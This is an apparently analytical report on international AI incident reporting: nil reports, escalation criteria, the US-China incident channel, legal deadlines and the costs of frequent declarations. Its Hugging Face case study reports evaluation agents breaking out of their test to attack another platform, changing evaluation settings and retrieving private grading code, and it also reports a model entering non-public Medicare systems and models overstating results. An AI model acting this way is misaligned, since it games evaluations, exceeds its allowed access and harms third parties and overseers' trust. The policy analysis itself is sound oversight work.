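In the same survey, 13% of respondents had never notified WHO of a potential emergency. Their countries may have had none, failed to detect one, or chosen not to report it. In any system of event-triggered reports, other governments cannot tell which of these explains a lack of reports. This weakness would be severe for AI, where a government may hear nothing for months about another country's internal models.

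How much a government can infer from silence depends on how likely a real event is to produce a report. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a notifiable AI event happens in another country in a given month. If 90% of such events lead to a report, a month of silence lowers the chance that one has happened to about 2%. If developers detect only half of such events, and their government reports only 60% of those, silence lowers the chance only to about 15%, so the recipient has learned very little.

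One remedy is a nil report, a scheduled statement that nothing reportable has happened. For example, a named official might have to state each month that the country's developers had detected no notifiable event. An official who wanted to conceal an event would have to sign a false statement, which is riskier than failing to send a notice. The official would also have a reason to check with the developers before signing. If the statement did not arrive, other governments would notice within days and could ask why.

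Nil reports help less with events that nobody has detected. If officials in the example always reported what they knew, because none of them would sign a false statement, developers would still miss half of the events. The chance of an undisclosed event after a nil report would then be about 11%. If developers instead detected 90% of events and officials still reported 60% of those, the chance would be similar, at 10%. It would fall to 2% only if both detection and reporting improved.

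A nil report should describe the testing as well as the result. The statement "No model crossed the hacking threshold" is more informative if the state adds which models the developers tested, when, and with what tools. Without these details, an official could truthfully sign the statement every month for a company that had stopped testing.

Polio surveillance includes checks on whether health workers are looking for cases. Clinics send in regular reports even when they have seen no suspected case. Health authorities also expect to find at least one case a year of sudden limb paralysis from causes other than polio for every 100,000 children under 15. If a district finds fewer, they suspect that it is missing cases and do not assume that it is free of polio. Similarly, a large AI developer that reported no minor security incidents or near misses for a year would deserve questions about its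 monitoring.

The health regulations also include a yearly report, in which each country assesses its ability to detect and handle emergencies rather than reporting the emergencies themselves. For 2023, 194 of 196 states submitted one. If a country reports that its laboratories are weak, others have less reason to assume that no emergency has occurred just because it hasn't reported one. But countries may rate themselves too generously.

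Under the 2005 regulations, WHO can also draw on news reports and other unofficial sources without waiting for governments, and then ask the state concerned to verify them. A slide presentation from PAHO (2023) gives a monthly average of about 1,000 relevant signals, which lead to 35 new events. Governments therefore have less to gain from concealing an outbreak that journalists or doctors may reveal anyway. Researchers and customers could be similar sources for AI models in public use. For internal models, the outside sources would mostly be evaluators, whistleblowers and the victims of an incident.

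### Which AI incidents should cross borders

In 2026, researchers began to work out when an AI incident in one country should trigger an international response. The most detailed proposal comes from a team at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a process in which an official works through eight criteria in order.

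The official first asks whether AI helped to cause the incident, and then whether existing rules exclude the incident, as they may for military uses. Three kinds of incident then go straight to international escalation, even if nobody has confirmed any harm: assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, and the developer's loss of control over a model.

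For any other incident, the official checks whether it shares a root cause with earlier ones, in which case they count together. The remaining criteria concern:

- the type and severity of the harm, on a five-level scale
- whether containing it requires other countries' help
- whether it does irreversible damage that affects other countries
- whether it was a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere.

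The result is to escalate the incident, to issue a lesser alert, or to discard it.

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten documented incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The criteria worked well for sudden, serious events in which AI played a clear role, such as a Chinese-linked group's use of Anthropic's Claude Code for cyber-espionage in several countries. In that case, one of the governments entitled to an international warning might have been connected to the attackers.

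The strongest part of the proposal is that some triggers do not require confirmed harm. A developer may see that someone has copied its weights but cannot see what the thief does with them. Gomez and colleagues point out that under California's SB 53, such a theft is reportable only if it results in death, injury or property damage. The EU's AI Act also mostly requires reports only after harm occurs. The nuclear convention and the health regulations do not, and it is hard to see why AI should be different.

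The order of the questions causes a problem, however. One test case, an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, was discarded because investigators had not confirmed that AI played a part. Examining a suspect's computer can take weeks. The nuclear convention lets states report an "assumed or established cause", and the same could be allowed in AI notices.

The severity scale was another weak point, as two cases show. People used xAI's Grok to mass-produce sexualised images of real people, at about 6,700 images an hour at the peak, and roughly 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. The paper records both cases as escalated on the combined severity of many small harms, but it also finds that neither reached level 4, the minimum for "severe", in any single category when measured against the scale's numerical descriptions. The decisions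 to escalate therefore depended on the assessors' judgment more than the flowchart suggests.

Harms of this kind also have no clear beginning. If 500,000 affected users counted as an incident, the trigger would fire every week. Gomez and colleagues propose setting a normal level and reporting only abnormal changes in the harm's rate, severity or distribution, much as banks monitor fraud losses. This again uses the threshold method and requires developers to measure the same thing in the same way long enough to establish what is normal.

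Gomez and colleagues set out to identify incidents that need a coordinated response, which is a narrower aim than reassuring a rival. Their proposal therefore does not cover everything another government would want to know. Its criteria apply to incidents, so an internal model that became very good at hacking but had not yet caused an incident would not trigger them. A defence ministry might also care most about the military uses that existing rules exclude.

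They also find that developers are usually the first to see a hazard and have the least incentive to report it, which they see as an argument for mandatory reporting. Gomez and Machado add in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a summary for a general audience, that some incidents leave no sign in any developer's systems. For instance, intelligence agencies and journalists uncovered several state-run influence campaigns that a reporting duty on companies alone would have missed.

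The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, launched a report in Geneva in July 2026 that calls for a global compact on extreme AI risks. GCSP's article about the report urges a common definition of a critical AI safety incident and a reporting window of about 72 hours. The definition could include theft of model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks, failed biological safeguards, deception that defeats safety measures, and significant loss of control.

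The article presents 72 hours as consistent with practice in aviation, nuclear power and public health. The nuclear convention is stricter on paper, since it requires states to give notice "forthwith", which rules out a three-day wait. The health regulations come to 72 hours only if a state takes the full 48 hours to assess an event and another 24 to report it.

The article does not specify when the 72 hours would start. If they started when a company confirmed an incident, weeks of internal investigation could come first. If they started at the first suspicion, companies would send some mistaken warnings. The health regulations set a separate limit on assessment, which stops a state from postponing the deadline by continuing to investigate.

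## The US-China incident channel and the path from developer to foreign government

The United States and China are home to nearly all frontier developers. In September 2026 they agreed on their first AI measure, a promise to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents when they occur. They made no similar promise about a yearly declaration.

### From Beijing in May to Washington in September

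President Trump and President Xi discussed an official AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recounts that China's foreign ministry then announced such a dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He also doubted that the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

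The leaders did not formalise the dialogue in May, and relations worsened over the summer. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the output of American models. China called the accusation groundless (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

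On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) quotes Bessent as hoping to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Chinese state media said only that the two had discussed AI issues. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, the United States had kept its chip export controls out of the proposal, and a day later Beijing had not said whether it accepted. Beijing had accepted by the end of that week, after Xi's state visit to Washington.

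Neither government has explained why it preferred an incident channel to a regular exchange of data, but the likely reason is that the channel requires much less of them. To exchange yearly declarations, they would have had to agree on a format and then collect facts about their companies' best models, while one was accusing the other's companies of copying. A government can warn of an incident without describing how a developer built the model. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the mechanism requires no strategic trust, only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable.

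### Two versions of one agreement

The White House published its account late on 25 September, and China's State Council followed on the 26th. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts, which are nearly identical. In each, the two countries promise a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

The most visible difference is the name of the technology. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House maintained both sides had agreed to use the new term, but China wrote "AI" in both places.

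The term "SI" probably does no harm as long as everyone takes it to mean AI. But researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An official who wanted to avoid sending an embarrassing notice could argue that no such system was involved. The word "incident" is even easier to dispute, because neither government defined it.

The dates also differ slightly, since the White House expected the next exchange "by" November and China expected it "in" November. A meeting in October would have satisfied only the American version. Neither government said how often the dialogue would meet after that. Still, the dialogue adds periodic meetings to an arrangement otherwise triggered by events, and officials could use them to ask about incidents that never led to a notice.

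The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Depending on how they write the rules, an incident involving a military AI system might fall under one channel, both, or neither.

### What was still open in November

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the two governments were setting up a direct way to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. He also wanted them to compare how they test advanced models before release. According to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the plans included no commitment to slow AI development.

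A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify which incidents would require a notice, who would staff the channel, or what a government should do after receiving a warning. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

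Chinese commentators had noticed the same gaps. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, attributed the lack of detail to a shortage of time in September. It proposed that the November talks settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. It also called for consequences if a side failed to report, which would make the channel much more demanding than the voluntary one that Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommend. A penalty might discourage concealment, but it would also give both governments a reason to keep the list of reportable incidents very short.

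Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism. On 24 November, Abiri's opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next exchange as scheduled for that month. By early December, neither government had announced that the exchange had taken place.

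Abiri's main concern is that an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong. Abiri therefore wants the two governments to next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent's interest in comparing pre-release tests fits this proposal, though comparing methods would not show either government what the other's newest model can do.

### Calls that nobody answered

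The existing emergency lines between the two countries have a poor record. Karson and Koh recall that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. China left a separate line between the defence ministries unused when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022 and during the balloon dispute of 2023. It never formally suspended that line, but it cancelled several other military talks over Pelosi's visit.

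Officials must also give 48 hours' notice to arrange a call on the defence line, and a fast-moving cyberattack may be over by then. Better equipment or shorter notice would solve that problem but would not have helped in the four cases above, because China's leaders were showing displeasure by not talking.

The Belgrade embassy bombing is the most worrying precedent for AI. The United States wanted to explain that the bombing was an accident. An American official would be in much the same position trying to explain that a company's AI agents had attacked a Chinese bank without anyone's instructions, and the Chinese government might be just as angry and suspicious.

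One remedy is to send written notices instead of calling. Under New START, each side could send a notice without waiting for the other to agree to a conversation. A duty officer in Beijing could likewise receive a message about an AI incident even if no minister wanted to discuss it, and the Chinese government would have the information when it decided how to respond.

Regular contact might also help. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) urge the two governments to get used to talking before a crisis comes. Karson and Koh similarly want officials to keep the channel working through routine exchanges. Operators of the Moscow-Washington hotline sent each other hourly test messages, so they would have noticed a broken connection quickly. Officials could use routine exchanges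 about AI to agree on terms, update contact details and discuss minor incidents. They would then already know one another when a major incident occurred.

The objection is that a government can cancel routine exchanges too. China called off routine military talks in 2022, and Russia stopped sending its New START notices after twelve years. An established routine makes silence more noticeable and perhaps a little more damaging to the government that stops communicating, but it does not prevent the government from stopping.

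Karson and Koh would also put civilian agencies in charge, because political disputes tend to disrupt military contacts first. In one version of their plan, the State Department, which already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, would lead for the United States. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with frontier developers, would supply the technical knowledge. The Chinese counterparts would be the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI.

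The proposal would limit the channel to shared risks, such as malfunctions, thefts by third parties and misuse by non-state actors, and handle incidents that clearly involve a hostile state elsewhere. That limit is a sensible way to keep espionage disputes out of the channel. But it is hard to apply in the first hours, when a warning would be most useful, because the victim may not know whether a government, a criminal or an unsupervised model is responsible. A government that had ordered an attack could also use the channel to blame a runaway model, so the recipient would need some evidence, such as logs from the developer, before it could safely believe the message.

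The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, had more ambitious plans for September. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed an "AI red phone", but also four further steps:

- an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI
- a working group, with a date for its next meeting, to compare how each country tests and restricts models
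- a joint declaration in favour of publishing research on how to align and control AI
- a joint statement by the two presidents.

The governments accepted something close to the first proposal and set a month for further talks. They published separate texts instead of a joint statement and left the definition for later. The think tank's larger aim, to begin discussing how to slow the development of the most advanced AI, made no progress. Bessent had said on 8 September that the United States could not pause because China would not.

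The definition would have been the most useful addition for an incident channel. The idea came from the Chinese side, where a state television post had called for separating genuine security threats from technological competition. Without such a distinction, an American warning about a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, could look to Beijing like an attempt to hold back a competitor.

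### Five steps from an incident to another capital

A working channel would cover only the last part of the route. An incident happens, the developer detects it, the developer tells its government, the government decides whether to tell another country, and the other country receives the message. If the four intervals between these steps are detection time *t₁*, domestic reporting time *t₂*, decision time *t₃* and transmission time *t₄*, then

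total reporting delay = t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄

The US-China agreement is meant to make *t₄* very short. It should take hours or even minutes once somebody is on duty at both ends. But a faster line doesn't shorten the other three intervals, and Karson and Koh acknowledge that incident reporting inside both countries is underdeveloped. They would start anyway, because waiting for mature domestic systems could take too long. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was a key missing element.

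A strict legal deadline for reporting an incident achieves less when the developer takes longer to detect it. Suppose a government takes three days to decide on a notice and send it. If the developer detects the incident after one day, cutting its reporting deadline from 15 days to 3 reduces the total delay from 19 days to 7, or by 63%. If detection takes 30 days, the same cut reduces the total delay from 48 days to 36, or by 25%.

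No law sets a deadline for *t₃*, and it may be the longest interval. The home government may want to protect a company's secrets, repair a vulnerability before describing it, or avoid embarrassment. Several departments may have to agree. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Officials could decide in advance what such a notice may contain, so that they would not have to negotiate every sentence during an incident.

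### When the legal clocks start

Deadlines for *t₂* already exist in some places, but they start at different moments and send the report to different offices.

| Rule | Deadline | Clock starts when the developer | First recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Learns of the incident or determines that it occurred, depending on the version | State financial regulator |
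| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovers the incident | State Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour notice a suitable authority such as the police |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Becomes aware that its model was involved | EU AI Office |

The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 started the 72-hour reporting period when a developer learned of an incident, or of facts that gave it a reasonable belief that one had occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement of the final deal described 72 hours from "determining" that an incident had occurred, which would let a developer investigate at length before the period began.

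In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, such as harm to people's health. Each period begins when the company learns that its model was involved, which may be well after the victim noticed the damage.

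The European rules also create the shortest existing path from an American developer to a foreign authority, because the company reports directly to the AI Office and the US government has no part in the decision. China has no such arrangement with American companies. Its cybersecurity rules require network operators to report major incidents to the Chinese authorities within hours, but they do not require those authorities to tell anyone abroad.

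In the United States, a developer's incident report has to go from a state agency to the federal government before it can reach China, because California's emergency office and New York's financial regulator do not conduct foreign relations. SB 53 allows California to pass incident reports to the federal government but does not require it to do so. If developers sent their reports to CAISI at the same time, the federal government would not have to wait for a state agency to decide what to forward.

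### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was running the agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and believed they were isolated. METR later found that about 1,200 of them had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

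A foreign government would have had good reasons to want an early warning. Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, distribute models through Hugging Face, and a security official in Beijing might have wondered whether the intruders had altered any of them. The official might also have suspected the US government, since the agents came from an American company and were very good at hacking.

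When such a government could have learned of the break-in depends mostly on when OpenAI discovered it. Suppose OpenAI discovered it on 19 July, when, by the company's account, five agents also ran commands on its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Suppose too that each deadline applied, and that Washington took three days to decide on a notice and send it.

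| Timetable | First authority informed by | Chinese government informed by |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours, as in New York | 22 July | 25 July |
| 5 days, as in the EU code for cybersecurity breaches | 24 July | No channel |
| 15 days, as in California | 3 August | 6 August |
| Yearly exchange on the Vienna timetable | | 15 December |
| Yearly exchange on the BWC timetable | | 15 April 2027 |

A yearly exchange would have been 149 days behind on the Vienna timetable and 270 days behind on the BWC's. The 149-day figure is generous because the Vienna data have no entry for past incidents. If OpenAI discovered the break-in a week earlier or later, the first three dates would move by a week, but the yearly dates would not change.

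OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly in July, at most 12 days after the assumed discovery, so other governments could have read about it before a Californian deadline would have expired. But the victim was another company, which could have reported the incident itself. The commands that the five agents ran on OpenAI's own machines had no outside victim, so a foreign government would have depended entirely on OpenAI to learn of them.

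It is also doubtful that any of the three rules required a report. New York's was not yet in force. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires actual harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could disagree about whether 700 agents leaving a hacking evaluation meet those conditions. The EU code names cyberattacks, but the underlying law covers models on the European market, and a model still under internal testing may not qualify. Even Karson and Koh's definition of "incident" might exclude the case, since it covers only dangers to life or property that demand an urgent, large-scale response.

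The explanation took longer than the disclosure, since METR published its investigation only in August. An early notice could have been limited to the fact that agents from a company's test had entered Hugging Face, that no government had directed them, and whether the company could stop them. The Center for American Progress wanted American officials to supply the rest in September by opening the AI dialogue with a technical briefing on the incident and taking questions from the Chinese side. The officials could have explained to Beijing how the company lost control of the agents, but would have had to leave out details that could help someone repeat the attack.

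A US-China channel would not have helped Australia in an earlier incident. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a statistics service run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patient records. The press was reporting the case by 27 September, about three to four months after it happened. Karson and Koh favour a two-country channel because it is easier to agree on and run, but Australia would have needed a warning from OpenAI or, under some other arrangement, from the United States.

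## What more frequent reporting costs

The planned US-China channel might carry a few messages a year. Monthly declarations about frontier models would mean far more work for the governments and companies that write them and the officials who read them. Many governments already struggle to report once a year.

### Late and unread declarations

Until 2021, no more than half of the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) filed a declaration in any year, according to *BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024). The paper counts 104 declarations for 2023, excluding duplicates. *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (CBW Events, 2025) gives 106 for 2023 and 113 for 2024, a record and about 60% of the parties. In 2025, 108 of 189 parties had filed by 12 September, nearly five months after the deadline, according to *Convention on the Prohibition of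 the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2025).

Only 67 returns arrived by the deadline that year, though that was up from 39 in 2020. These figures come from the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), a machine-generated transcript of a meeting in Geneva. The head of the support unit credited much of the recent growth to training, which had reached 1,888 people from 145 parties since 2022. The number of parties that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35. But donations from a few governments pay for most of the training, and the progress could reverse if those donations stop.

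Few officials read what other countries send. In late 2024 the unit polled about 60 of the officials who coordinate their countries' declarations, and 29% said they never looked at another country's declaration, 30% hardly ever did, and 7% did so regularly. The sample was not representative, and officials who attend a workshop on the BWC are probably more interested in the declarations than those who don't. The online archive received about 34,000 page views in its first 17 months, or roughly 15 for each of the 2,300 declarations stored in it, and some of those visitors came to file their own.

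No one reads the returns on behalf of all the parties. The support unit has four staff, and its reports cover only how many states filed. The 53 experts interviewed by Shearer and colleagues, most of them from national delegations, said that even well-resourced governments read selectively, starting with returns from neighbours and from countries they suspect. Low readership discourages filing, because a ministry has trouble justifying weeks of work on a document that nobody may read.

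### Declarations that the law requires

The Chemical Weapons Convention legally requires states to declare each year's activities within 90 days of the year's end, and inspectors visit many of the declared plants. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), a note from the treaty organisation's secretariat, reports that 72 states met the deadline of 31 March 2026. Six of them declared that they had nothing to report.

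A year earlier, 76 states had filed on time, and 25 more filed over the next twelve months. Belgium, Iraq and Latvia were one day late, and Kuwait was almost a year late.

| | BWC returns filed in 2025 | Chemical declarations for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Filed on time | 67 | 76 |
| Filed by the later count | 108, after five months | 101, after a year |
| Share of filers on time | 62% | 75% |

The gap between the two regimes is probably wider than the table shows, since any BWC returns that arrived after September would lower the 62%. Comparing on-time submissions as a share of all parties would be misleading. The 72 on-time chemical declarations came from only 37% of the convention's 193 parties, but many of the others have no relevant chemicals or plants to declare, while every BWC party is expected to submit a return.

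A legal duty does not guarantee that states will keep reporting. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports, also requires yearly reports. States submitted 87% of the reports due for 2015 but only 69% of those due for 2024, as the number of states required to report rose from 61 to 113.

States are most punctual when they declare their chemical plans for the coming year. For 2026, 24 states declared planned production of the chemicals most closely tied to weapons, and three of them were late. Of the 37 that declared planned activities with less restricted chemicals, two were late. Most of these states have large chemical industries and officials who do this work every year. The United States and China met all of these deadlines and also filed their reports on 2024 and 2025 on time.

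Poor participation in the BWC exchange is therefore weak evidence against frequent AI reports between the United States and China. It is stronger evidence against a worldwide scheme that would require every government to file, including those that have no frontier developer and only one official for all arms control.

### Who bears which cost

More frequent reporting would mean more work for the officials and company staff who compile the reports. In the support unit's poll, 33% of officials spent more than two weeks on the yearly BWC return. The same few people often also report on health emergencies and weapons controls, and many have no legal power to demand information from other ministries. An official who spent twelve working days on each return and started from scratch every month would need 144 days a year, about two thirds of a working year.

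In practice, delegations update last year's return, which is much quicker than writing a new one. The first return takes the most effort, and states that file one tend to continue. Shearer and colleagues found that of 128 parties that had filed at least once by 2020, 88 filed in at least half of the years after their first return. Governments could likewise limit a frequent AI report to entries that had changed. They could also accept documents that companies already write for regulators, such as the risk summaries that California requires, so that safety teams would not have to describe the same test more than once.

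More frequent reports would give the recipients more to read. If the 113 BWC returns of 2024 had come monthly, there would have been 1,356. One of the experts recalled an estimate that translating even the yearly returns by hand would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half of the Convention's budget. There would be far fewer AI declarations, because only a few countries would have frontier models to report on, but a foreign ministry would need someone who could tell whether a higher test score mattered. A shared secretariat could do much of this work once for everyone. At the Geneva meeting, Switzerland wanted the BWC support unit to report on the content of the returns as well as their number, and 77% of the officials in the poll saw value in discussing the returns together. Iran, however, objected to any use of open sources in such a compilation.

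More frequent reports would reveal more of a developer's trade secrets. An annual score shows how far its models have come, but monthly scores also show when progress sped up. A competitor could match that date to a new data centre or a published paper and make a good guess at the cause. Competitors also gain little from learning what a model could do last year, but a great deal from learning what an unreleased one can do now. However, a government worried about the unreleased model wants the same current information.

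For a government, the corresponding loss is a military lead. A state ahead in AI-assisted hacking would tell its rival each month which defences to repair, and possibly how long the lead is likely to last. Reporting a broad band instead of a score would reduce both kinds of loss. It would also mean fewer updates, because most small improvements would stay within the band. States could restrict who sees the reports too, as 65% of those filing BWC returns did in 2025, but then outside researchers could not help with the analysis.

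False alarms take up the recipient's time and could provoke an overreaction. Suppose 2% of reports contain a mistake or a freak test result that looks like a dangerous jump in capability. With yearly reports, a recipient would see one such alarm every 50 years on average. The chance of at least one in a given year rises to about 22% with monthly reports and 65% with weekly reports. Officials who have spent several weekends on false alarms will take the next alarm less seriously, even if it is real.

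If errors were independent, a second test before sending the report would cut the share of reports that pass on a false alarm to 0.04%, and the yearly chance of a false alarm with monthly reports to about 0.5%. Repeating a badly designed test would repeat its error, so the second test should use different tasks or testers. It would also take time, which the sender might not have if the jump were real.

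When developers arrange their work around the reporting rules, they harm honest competitors as well as the recipients of the reports. A developer could leave a new model unreported for almost twelve months under a yearly reference date, but for only a few weeks under monthly dates. If reporting is instead triggered when a training run exceeds a certain amount of compute, a developer can stop just short of that amount, or split one run into two and count them separately. Governments could prevent some of this by adding up the compute used in related runs.

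It would be worse if a developer delayed a safety test because a high score would require it to report. Everyone, including the developer, would then know less than they would without the trigger. One remedy is to include the testing timetable in the declaration, so that the developer would also have to report any skipped test.

More frequent reporting creates more deadlines to miss, and in a crisis other governments may take a late report as a sign of hostility. If a government has a 10% chance of being late with any one report, it will miss at least one of twelve monthly deadlines in 72% of years. Belgium can file its chemical weapons declaration late, on 1 April, without anyone suspecting it of hiding weapons. China would be far more suspicious of a late American report on internal models that was due in the week of a large cyberattack on China.

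That mistake would hurt both sides, but it is fairly easy to prevent. The OPCW asks states that expect to be late to tell its secretariat in advance, and Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore did so before the 2026 deadline. An AI exchange could add a short grace period and a standard message giving the reason for the delay and a new date. But it should not be so lenient that lateness becomes normal. Russia's refusal to send its military data for 2023 stood out because nearly all the other states had sent theirs. Under the BWC, only about a third of the parties file on time, so other states can infer almost nothing about a party from a return that is still missing in May.

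### The cheapest interval

A simple model can weigh these costs against the harm done by old information. Let *c* be the cost of one report, including compiling, checking and reading it. Let *s* be the harm per month for each month of the information's age. If reports come every T months with a reporting delay of d, their average age is d + T/2, and the total cost per month is

c/T + s(d + T/2)

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its slope, −c/T² + s/2, is zero, which gives

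T = √(2c/s)

The delay adds *sd* to the cost of every timetable, so it is worth shortening, but it does not affect how often states should report.

Suppose that one report a year was the right choice for armies, and that ageing is nine times as harmful for information about AI, while a report costs the same. The best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the harm, so it would fall by a factor of three, from twelve months to four. If states instead divided the interval by nine and reported about every six weeks, they would have fresher information but would have to produce nine reports a year instead of one.

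Leaving aside *sd*, the six-week timetable and the yearly report would each cost 67% more than the four-month timetable. A smaller mistake, such as reporting every six months, would add only 8%, so governments do not need precise values of *c* and *s* to choose a sensible timetable. This helps because the factor of nine is only an illustration and nobody knows the real one.

Harm may also grow faster than the age of the declared figure. If harm is proportional to the figure's error, and the true value doubles every four months, each additional month does more harm than the one before. If this harm curve starts out as steep as the straight line in the four-month example, and reports arrive immediately, the best interval falls from four months to about 3.3.

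The reporting delay now affects the best interval too, because each further month of aging does more harm when information is already old on arrival. With the BWC's delay of three and a half months, the best interval is about two and a half months. A ministry that prepares its reports slowly should therefore send them more often, though it may be the least able to do so.

Some stock exchanges have required company accounts quarterly and others every six months, but research comparing the two would not provide usable values for *c* or *s*. Economists mostly ask whether frequent accounts make it cheaper for a firm to raise money, or tempt managers to cut long-term investment to improve the next quarter's profit. Both effects depend on investors who can buy or sell the shares within minutes. A government that reads an AI declaration has no share price to react to, and it worries about attack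 more than profit.

### What automation could save

Software could reduce *c* considerably. Developers already store their test results, training records and incident logs electronically, and a program could copy them into an agreed format every night. AI models could draft the explanations, but somebody would have to check them, because models have overstated their own results in research write-ups.

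Experience with the BWC suggests that states may be slow to use such tools. Since March 2024 they have been able to fill in the forms on a new online platform, but only 30 of the 102 returns received by mid-August 2025 were submitted through it. The platform also offers automatic translation, which could save much of the $1 million that translators would cost. Shearer and colleagues explain, however, that it works only for public returns because it relies on outside software, and that most states restrict access to theirs.

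Another reported worry is that there are too few returns to train software to analyse them. Current language models have largely removed that obstacle, since they can compare this year's return with last year's without special training. A government would still need a model that it trusted with confidential documents, probably one running on its own computers.

Someone also has to decide what other states may see. Suppose preparing a report takes ten working days, eight to collect the information and two to check it for secrets. If software did all the collecting, *c* would fall by four fifths, and the best interval in the example would drop from four months to about seven or eight weeks. The two days of checking would be the only work left, and they would be hard to shorten because a mistake could give a competitor something its rival had spent years developing.

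Automation does even less about the loss from disclosure itself, which the model has so far ignored. Let *p* be what the sender gains per month for each month older the information is when others see it. The harm of ageing to the two sides together is then s − p instead of *s*, and the best interval becomes

T = √(2c/(s − p))

If *p* is three quarters of *s*, the best interval rises from four months to eight. Automated collection would cut it to about three and a half months.

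If *p* is larger than *s*, however, longer intervals are always better, and the two sides together would gain most from leaving that entry out, even if software could write the reports for free. The details of how a developer trained its newest model may well fall into this category. A plain statement that an internal model has crossed an agreed hacking threshold is less likely to, because it reveals little and a neighbour badly needs it.

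## How long treaty regimes take to change what is reported

Reports cannot cover a subject that the agreed form leaves out, even if they become cheaper and more punctual. States have to change the form to add the subject, and they last changed the forms under the Vienna Document and the BWC in 2011.

### The Vienna Document since 1990

States adopted the Vienna Document in 1990 and revised it in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011. The gaps between versions grew from about two years to twelve, and fifteen years have now passed since the last revision. The 1992 revision mainly brought in fifteen new states, the 1994 one changed the rules on announcing and observing exercises, and the 1999 one added a chapter on regional measures.

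According to the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011*, states have not updated the thresholds for announcing military exercises since 1992. European armies have shrunk a great deal since then, so an exercise that reaches the 9,000-troop threshold is now a much larger undertaking for most of them, and fewer exercises have to be announced.

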